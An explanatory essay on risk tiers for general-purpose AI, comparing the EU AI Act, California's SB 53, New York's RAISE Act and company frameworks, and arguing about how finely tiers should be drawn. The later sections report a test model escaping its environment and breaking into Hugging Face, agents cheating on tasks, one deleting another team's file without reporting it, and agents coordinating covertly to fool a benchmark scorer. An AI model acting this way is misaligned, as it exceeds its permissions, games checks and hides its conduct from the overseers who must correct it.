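# Risk tiers for general-purpose AI: why a few may be too coarse, and how to draw them

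## What risk tiers are and which ones are in force

A risk tier is a class of AI models that carry the same duties because they are judged to pose similar risk. A threshold is the value of a measure at which a model moves from one tier to the next. Lawmakers use tiers because rules that suit the most powerful models would make little sense for a small model from a university group. The European Union, California and New York have enacted tiers for the most powerful models, and the leading AI companies have drawn up their own. None of these schemes has more than a handful of tiers. Critics argue that so few tiers lump together models that differ widely in what they can do and how much harm they could cause.

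In EU law, the case for tiers rests on the principle of proportionality, under which a legal burden must be necessary for the aim it serves. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola points out in *Rebuilding the pyramid* that the EU's definition of AI is so broad that it covers many applications that threaten nobody. Equal burdens on all of them would be disproportionate, so the law sorts them by risk and sets rules for each class. Sorting a product into the wrong class can leave a danger unaddressed or make the maker of a harmless product pay for precautions that protect no one.

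### Models, systems and floating-point operations

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed of these laws, separates models from systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. An AI system is a product built on one or more models, with its own interface, tools and safeguards. A recruiter's software for sorting CVs and a hobbyist's recipe assistant are separate systems, but both may run on the same model, and the model's maker may not know that either exists.

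Under this distinction, a company that makes a model has duties for the model, and a company that builds a product on it has duties for the product. A company that does both has both sets of duties. An explanatory passage of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, confirms that the duties for models continue to apply in addition to those for systems.

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to distinguish the most powerful models from the rest. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, to improve those answers. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and one step of that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps, so it measures an amount of work, not a speed.

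The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that total as typically proportional to the model's size, measured by its number of parameters, multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. By that rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would take about 10^25 FLOP on the same data.

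### The EU's levels for uses of AI

The AI Act contains two separate sets of tiers, which causes much of the confusion about it. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

The better-known set of tiers applies to systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page draws it as a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains the nine uses that the Act bans, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial-recognition databases and, since December 2, 2026, apps that generate intimate pictures of people without their consent. High-risk uses come next, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Their providers will have to meet standards for data, documentation and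 quality management, though amendments in 2026 delayed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission's "limited risk" level covers transparency duties for systems such as those that interact with people or generate content. Everything else counts as minimal risk and has no mandatory requirements.

Even the division into four tiers is the Commission's simplification. Gil Gasiola observes that the Act explicitly defines only the high-risk level, and that its transparency rules apply alongside the other levels instead of forming one. A system for screening job applicants can be high-risk and also be subject to transparency rules. He also finds that the pyramid leaves out a level for systems that work in a sensitive area but pose no significant risk there. The Act has specific rules for these systems.

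These levels depend on how a model is used. The recipe assistant stays at minimal risk even if it runs on the most powerful model, and a CV sorter is high-risk even if it runs on a weak one. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate powerful models themselves, regardless of what anyone built on them, needed a different set of tiers.

### The EU's two tiers for general-purpose models

The Act has two tiers for models. The lower tier covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, and the upper tier covers those "with systemic risk".

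Both tiers apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these includes no numerical threshold. The European Commission's guidelines say that, as an indication, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. Its guidelines show companies how it intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

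Providers in the lower tier owe mostly paperwork. They must

- keep technical documentation up to date, for the companies that build on the model and, on request, for the authorities;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license can escape the documentation duty.

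A provider in the upper tier must meet all the lower tier's duties and also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack. The open-source exemption no longer applies. Systemic risk here means risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The effect must come either from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights.

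*Article 51*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets two conditions, either of which places a model in the upper tier. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The second is that the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists, and it must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII.

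The famous number comes in only at this point. Article 51 *presumes* high-impact capabilities when a model's cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. So the compute figure does not define the tier. It shifts the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) sets out how this works in practice:

1. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will.
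2. It may then argue, with evidence such as benchmark results, that its model does not belong in the upper tier.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons, and the provider's duties stay in effect while it decides.

A model below the 10^25 threshold is not presumed to belong in the upper tier, but it can still qualify on its capabilities or by designation. The European Commission explains in a set of questions and answers on the Act that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risk, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. It adds that membership of the upper tier may change as the state of the art moves. The definition refers to "the most advanced models", which are not the same in 2026 as in 2024, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

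The EU has not amended the threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in July 2026, left it unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's 43 amendments, and none of them changes Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The one change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a copy checked against the EU's official consolidated text, also describes the article as unchanged since its adoption. The Commission can still amend the threshold through a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

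These rules are now enforceable. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the power to enforce them with fines followed a year later; models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that the requests concerned systemic risk and went to more than thirty recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

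The same commentary points to a gap in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. Yet in the incident that did most to prompt the requests, an OpenAI model still in internal testing escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission's guidelines close part of the gap by starting a provider's duties when a model's first large training run begins. That helps with a model that eventually goes on sale, but probably much less with one that its maker never meant to sell.

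### California and New York

The American state laws start from the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026; the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) records that Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, and three of its definitions do the sorting:

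- A **frontier model** is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications.
- A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

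Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime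 by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators rewrote it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million test, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, and pay a share of that office's costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. None of this applies until January 1, 2027, when the whole article takes effect according to the state's official code, in the New York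 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Huxiu also discusses an Illinois act on AI safety measures that covers development as well as deployment.

The EU and California can treat the same model differently. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in Europe and America. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk and applies its full set of duties. California requires nothing, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP. If the start-up's next model takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California will require the short report and incident reporting, but no safety framework. If the company's revenue then passes $500 million, the framework becomes compulsory the following year, even though the model has not changed. The California legislature chose this deliberately. In its findings, it discussed sparing smaller companies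 behind the frontier and acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk too.

California's law goes further than the EU's in covering unreleased models. Its definition of a frontier developer is based on model training, and the framework and the regular summaries must cover the developer's internal use of its models. But it demands less of the models themselves. The EU requires providers in its upper tier to mitigate systemic risks, while California requires large developers to say how they will handle catastrophic risks and then do what they said. They choose the capability thresholds at which they will act.

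Those thresholds are the companies' own tiers, and most of the leading firms had them before any state required them. They are based on dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, rather than on compute. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists the best known: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which borrow from the safety levels of biology laboratories; the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels.

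| Regime | Measure | Number of tiers | What the top tier triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses of AI | What the system is for | Four, in the Commission's pyramid | A ban |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Two | Model evaluation, mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, then developer revenue above $500 million | Two | A published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on internal use |
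| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California | Two | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities in tests | Varies by company | Safeguards that each company sets for itself |

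## The argument that a few tiers are too coarse

The case that two tiers are too coarse rests on four premises:

1. Models within one tier differ widely in how much harm they could do.
2. Every model in a tier carries the same duties.
3. Some models therefore carry heavier duties than their risk warrants, and others lighter ones.
4. Better-drawn tiers would reduce this error by more than they would cost.

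A critic can accept every step of this argument except the last and still want only two tiers, because each extra tier adds to the burden on companies and regulators. Others may reject the first step by denying that a model has any risk of its own. EU lawmakers debated both points in the autumn of 2023, before they settled on two tiers for models.

### The dispute of 2023

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, a notion from product safety law, and had no tiers for models. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that the draft was out of date when it appeared, since GPT-3, a leading language model with no intended purpose, had come out ten months earlier. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers began adding rules for "foundation models", then the usual term for large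 models on which other companies build products.

The European Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted duties only where a general-purpose system might serve a high-risk use. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, notes that under the Council's version a provider could have escaped regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. Tiers offered a way to reconcile the two positions.

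The Future Society, a think tank, proposed three tiers in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (September 27, 2023). Generative AI systems, the products built on general-purpose models, would have the fewest duties. Type-I general-purpose models would have more, and Type-II models, the cutting edge, would have the full set. The Future Society counted more than 400 providers of generative systems, about 14 of Type-I models and about 10 of Type-II models. Six companies made both types of model, so the two upper tiers together would have held only about 18 companies.

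These tiers were based on generality, the breadth of what a model can do, which The Future Society thought "predicts quite well" how risky the model is. Training compute would stand in for generality until someone found a better measure. Companies know a model's training compute early, because compute is a large part of its cost.

The negotiators considered a different arrangement. In a note dated October 17, 2023, titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for two groups. "Very capable" models, those beyond the current state of the art, would undergo red-teaming (tests in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave) and regular compliance checks, and their providers would have to assess and mitigate risks. Providers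 of systems used "at scale", provisionally defined as 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, would also have to arrange red-teaming and manage risks. The groups overlap, so a company whose chatbot had 50 million users and ran on its own "very capable" model would have owed both sets of duties.

In a paper for lawmakers that October, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google objected to the overlap. It asked them to drop the tier for systems at scale, arguing that nobody had identified a risk specific to such systems. It also complained that nobody could say how a foundation model that was *not* very capable differed from any other general-purpose AI.

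Google also rejected thresholds based on size. It argued that two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in safety if only one of the developers has screened its data and tested the result. It also considered the number of users a poor guide, because a system with few users can do great harm if they make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people may use another system for trivial tasks. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, to define it and voluntary codes to settle the details.

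Google had a commercial interest in the outcome. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a wider push by large technology companies to limit the rules for foundation models. Still, Google's reasoning partly supports finer tiers. If models with equal compute differ so much in safety, a tier bounded by compute must contain models of very unequal safety. Google instead concluded that lawmakers should set fewer compute thresholds, and it admitted a weakness in its own alternative, capability tests. These were immature, and even a good one would not measure risk, because a weaker model can be more dangerous if someone uses it in a sensitive area or releases it in a form that lets others remove its safety filters.

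In November the debate shifted from how many tiers models should have to whether they should have tiers at all. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that several member states, including France and Germany, opposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Germany, France and Italy (2023) then circulated a joint paper arguing that the risk lies in the applications of AI and not in the technology. They rejected a two-tier approach and proposed codes of conduct instead. TIME, citing a European Parliament official, reported that the two-tier compromise had come from the Commission.

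In a second note under the same title, dated November 28, the Council of the European Union (2023) dropped the separate tier for systems at scale, leaving two tiers, and let models qualify for the upper tier through their reach. Training compute above 10^26 FLOP or at least 10,000 registered business users would create a presumption that counted toward that tier. The political agreement of December 8 lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

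Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the final threshold mainly to politics, saying that France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The drafts fit this account only loosely, because the threshold fell tenfold in the last days of the talks, and a lower threshold covers more models. But Kutterer reports that the negotiators discussed thresholds as low as 10^21, so the two governments may have prevented an even lower one.

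### Whether a model has a risk of its own

The position of France, Germany and Italy is also a serious objection to the first premise. If risk lies only in applications, two models in the same tier cannot differ in risk, because neither poses any until somebody uses it.

Ebers turns this point into a legal criticism of the EU's tiers for models. He argues that regulation is risk-based only if it is neutral about technology and regulates what people do with it. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so he thinks nobody can state precise standards for when its risks are systemic. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market or on society as a whole, which Ebers considers a different kind of thing. He concludes that the duties for the upper tier are inconsistent with a risk-based approach. Ebers acknowledges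 support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and describes the research as independent.

Kutterer disagrees, arguing that systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use, so a law that covers them has widened its categories of risk without abandoning regulation by risk. She compares this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives all online platforms some general duties and the very large ones heavier duties. But she shares some of Ebers's doubts about the definitions, which she calls tautological. She also observes that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in its smaller predecessors. That makes it hard to say which risks are "specific" to the most advanced models, as the AI Act requires systemic risks to be.

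Boine and Rolnick see the same mismatch between general-purpose models and a law based on intended purposes, but they blame the law. They conclude that the Act needs better provisions for such models.

The objection is only partly right, because some of the risk comes from the model itself. If a chatbot for chemistry students runs on a model that can give real help with a nerve agent, it is riskier than the same chatbot running on a model that cannot, even though the use is the same. Differences in use also affect risk, so tiers for models can capture only part of it, which is a reason to keep tiers for uses as well. How much models in the same tier differ has to be measured.

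### Duties that vary within a tier

The second premise is easier to attack, because a tier may only trigger scrutiny, with the real duties worked out case by case afterwards. Under the Council's note of November 28, codes of practice were to make the management of systemic risks proportionate to those risks, taking account of their severity and probability. Article 56 of the final Act contains much the same rule. So two providers in the upper tier have the same duty to "assess and mitigate", but one might meet it with a modest set of tests while the other needs months of expert red-teaming and tight controls on who can use the model.

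*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that EU lawmakers set the Act's risk levels by judging risk in the abstract, and that the requirements for high-risk systems then scale with each system's purpose and concrete risks. Likewise, California lets large developers set their own thresholds for action.

If duties can be adjusted this much, a law may need only one line, between models that deserve closer scrutiny and the rest. This is a good defense of a broad upper tier, but it doesn't help with models below the line. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the providers of those models have no substantial duties to manage risk. The lower tier requires paperwork, and adjusting that paperwork in proportion to risk would not make it a safety test.

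ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, shows how much can depend on where the line between tiers is drawn. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that releasing such a model could make biological weapons easier to develop. A typical precaution would be to restrict access, but the Act could require that only if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The paper finds that this classification does not seem possible under the current rules, which it attributes to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow reading of them in its guidelines. ESM3 is also a difficult case for The Future Society's plan, since a model can be dangerous in one field without being very general.

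Scaling duties within a broad tier also has a drawback. The provider usually makes the first judgment about how much to require for each model, and it saves money by requiring less. The regulator can correct that judgment only if it has the staff and access to check the provider's work.

### When unequal risks can carry equal duties

Models in a tier can differ in risk and carry identical duties without anyone being over- or under-regulated, because some duties suit a wide range of risks. The burden of incident reporting varies with the harm a model causes, since a provider whose model causes no serious incidents has none to report. Protection against theft may be worth having for every model in the upper tier, even if some need it more than others.

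Duties can be fitted to models only as closely as the available information allows. If no available test can distinguish two models, it is sensible to give them the same duties. Veterinary scientists face a similar choice when they rate the risk of animal diseases. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* reports that, according to some authors, too few categories give low resolution and tend to overstate risk. More categories increase resolution, but they can make the final estimate less reliable when data are scarce or very uncertain.

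Ebers criticizes the Act for weighing only a product's risks, because he thinks the right regulatory burden also depends on its benefits. If he is right, two equally risky models might warrant different duties, and sorting models by risk alone, however finely, would still give some of them the wrong duties.

So the third premise holds best for duties that cost a lot and whose value varies with risk, such as thorough testing of a model or restrictions on access to it. There is good reason to think that the same tiers can be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Ebers finds both errors in the EU's levels for uses of AI. A tool that merely detects duplicates in a dataset can fall within a listed high-risk area, and its maker must then show and document that it deserves an exemption. Robots that talk every day with elderly people in care may fall outside the high-risk level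 and go largely unregulated, although he sees many risks to those people. He traces these errors to closed categories with a sharp break between them, and the two tiers for models are structured the same way.

### How much error each line removes

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the error shrinks as lawmakers add tiers. Suppose each model has a risk between 0 and 1, and models are spread evenly over this range. Lawmakers divide the range into *k* tiers of equal width, and each tier's duties are exactly right for a model at its midpoint. A model's mismatch is the distance between its risk and that midpoint. Squaring the mismatch gives large errors disproportionate weight.

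In a tier of width *w*, the models lie evenly between *w*/2 below the midpoint and *w*/2 above it, and the average of the squared distances is *w*²/12. The width is 1/*k*, so the mean squared mismatch across all models is

1/(12*k*²)

That comes to 0.083 for one tier, 0.021 for two, 0.009 for three and 0.005 for four. The first line removes three-quarters of the original error, the second another 14 percent and the third about 5 percent. Part of this steep decline comes from squaring the distances. With plain distances the average is 1/(4*k), and the first three lines remove a half, a sixth and a twelfth of the original error. By either measure, most of the gain comes from the first few lines, which favors the laws now in force.

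But suppose a few models carry most of the risk. Say 90 of 100 models have risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other ten have risks spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. Those ten then carry 55 percent of the total risk. The table gives the mean squared mismatch, first for tiers of equal width and then for tiers with boundaries chosen to suit these models. Each tier's duties still fit its midpoint.

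| Tiers | Equal widths | Lines placed to suit the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1900 | 0.1900 |
| 2 | 0.0386 | 0.0075 (line at 0.1) |
| 3 | 0.0139 | 0.0024 (lines at 0.1 and 0.55) |
| 4 | 0.0063 | 0.0015 (lines at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7) |

Where the line is drawn now matters more than the number of tiers. Two tiers divided at 0.1 leave about half as much error as three tiers of equal width. The ten riskiest models account for nine-tenths of the remaining error, so the next line should divide them. A line at 0.55 would remove two-thirds of the remaining error, while a line at 0.05, through the middle of the 90 safer models, would remove less than a tenth.

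If real models resemble this second group, critics have a better case for dividing the upper tier than for adding tiers throughout. However, the illustration makes regulators' task easier by assuming that they know each model's risk. It also treats too much regulation and too little as equally bad. If leaving one very dangerous model almost unregulated is far worse than burdening fifty harmless ones, boundaries near the top of the risk scale are more useful than the table suggests.

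### Cox on risk matrices

Researchers criticized coarse risk categories long before anyone proposed tiers for AI models. A risk matrix is a table that rates frequency along one side and severity along the other, with a level of risk, such as low, medium or high, in each cell. Organizations use these tables for risks as varied as terrorism and highway construction. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. A matrix can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Cox concluded that organizations cannot allocate resources effectively based on these categories.

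Cox also found that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and that risk is frequency times severity. The matrix counts anything above 0.5 as "high", and rates a hazard as medium if one of the two is high and as low if neither is. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 is then rated medium, with a risk of 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as large. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would do worse than one who chose at random, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such cases.

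Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on Canadian data about twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, as Cox's argument requires, and risks within the low-risk category differed by a factor of 1,000. But every real infection rated medium was a larger risk than every one rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They judged the practical problem to be limited, and advised organizations to let matrices inform but not dictate their decisions.

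Researchers have drawn different lessons from this criticism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such categories with full probability distributions. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the categories for public hazard warnings but bases them on probabilistic forecasts.

Cox's point about resolution applies to any set of broad classes, including tiers for AI models. His point about reversed rankings applies only when two separate ratings are combined, so it doesn't apply to the EU's compute threshold, which uses one measure. But rankings could be reversed if a regulator combined ratings of capability and reach. A highly capable model with a few thousand users would correspond to the rare, severe hazard, and a weak model with a hundred million users to the common, mild one.

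## How much models in the same tier differ

The case for finer tiers assumes that models within one tier differ widely in how much harm they could do. Nobody can measure that directly, but researchers can measure relevant traits, such as a model's general capability, its skill at hacking, and how often it breaks a task's rules when working unsupervised. Models released in 2025 and 2026 differ a great deal in capability and behavior, though a model that looks bad on one measure may look good on another.

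### General capability above the EU's line

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, keeps a public database of AI models and estimates the compute used to train them. By June 2025, it had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

Any current count of models above 10^25 FLOP is a minimum. Our World in Data noted on December 2, 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Epoch finds candidates partly by looking for models that score at least as well on tests as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, which all used more than 10^25 FLOP. This search could miss a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly, so the list may understate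 how much models above the threshold differ in performance.

The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 94 times the EU's threshold and nine times California's. The EU's lower tier runs from roughly 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 100, so the upper tier is already almost as wide, and it has no ceiling. These figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch estimates the total when a developer doesn't publish one, for example from the hardware used.

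Compute measures the work that went into a model, so measuring what the model can do requires a separate scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were among the most advanced models of their day, which is how the AI Act defines its upper tier.

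Models released around the same time are much closer together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) recorded in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 in October 2026, just behind the leaders. So most of the spread among leading models comes from differences in age. Some older models have left the market, which narrows the range a regulator has to deal with.

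The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. The original GPT-4 had crossed the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so leading developers were already training above it when both the one-hour and the 27-hour models appeared.

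Neither scale measures danger. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and its latest figures come from a new and harder set, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable. Points on Epoch's index have no fixed meaning in terms of harm, so a score of 174 does not make a model 16 percent more dangerous than one that scores 150. Still, a model that can finish three days of skilled work unaided can do things, both good and bad, that a model limited to an hour's work can't, so it seems reasonable to test it more thoroughly.

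### How often agents cheat

Two equally capable models may behave differently when they act on someone's behalf. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

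Four of the 20 models in the test are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
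| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The models at the two ends of this table may not share a legal tier. GPT-6.2 Astra almost certainly belongs in the EU's upper tier, since its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is far above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4.7 very probably does too, because xAI is one of the four companies behind the seven highest compute estimates in Epoch's data. Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to place because it belongs to Google's cheaper line of models, and its training compute could fall on either side of the threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* that the model is subject to the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, but those apply in both tiers.

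Without Flash, cheating rates in the upper tier still range from 0.8 to about 51 percent. If Flash is in the lower tier, that hardly helps the case for two tiers, because the model that cheated most would face mainly paperwork while the one that cheated least would face the full set of duties. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Flash beat many large frontier models on a coding benchmark, so it is hard to justify its lighter duties by saying it is too weak to do much damage.

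California imposes its heaviest duties on the developer, so it matters less which tier Flash is in. OpenAI, Google and xAI almost certainly count as large frontier developers, so all three must write and follow a safety framework, however often their models cheat.

The scores are quite uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of models with similar scores may be due to chance, though chance could hardly explain a gap of 50 points. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

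Cheating depends heavily on the setting, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to write such a score into law. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from an initial 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more when told not to. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

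A model's behavior can also depend on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A model with a low score in Gray Swan's test might therefore do much worse in a large team.

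Faisal reports that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. OpenAI's newer models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's table. They may behave better than the July agents, but a test of ordinary tasks can't establish that.

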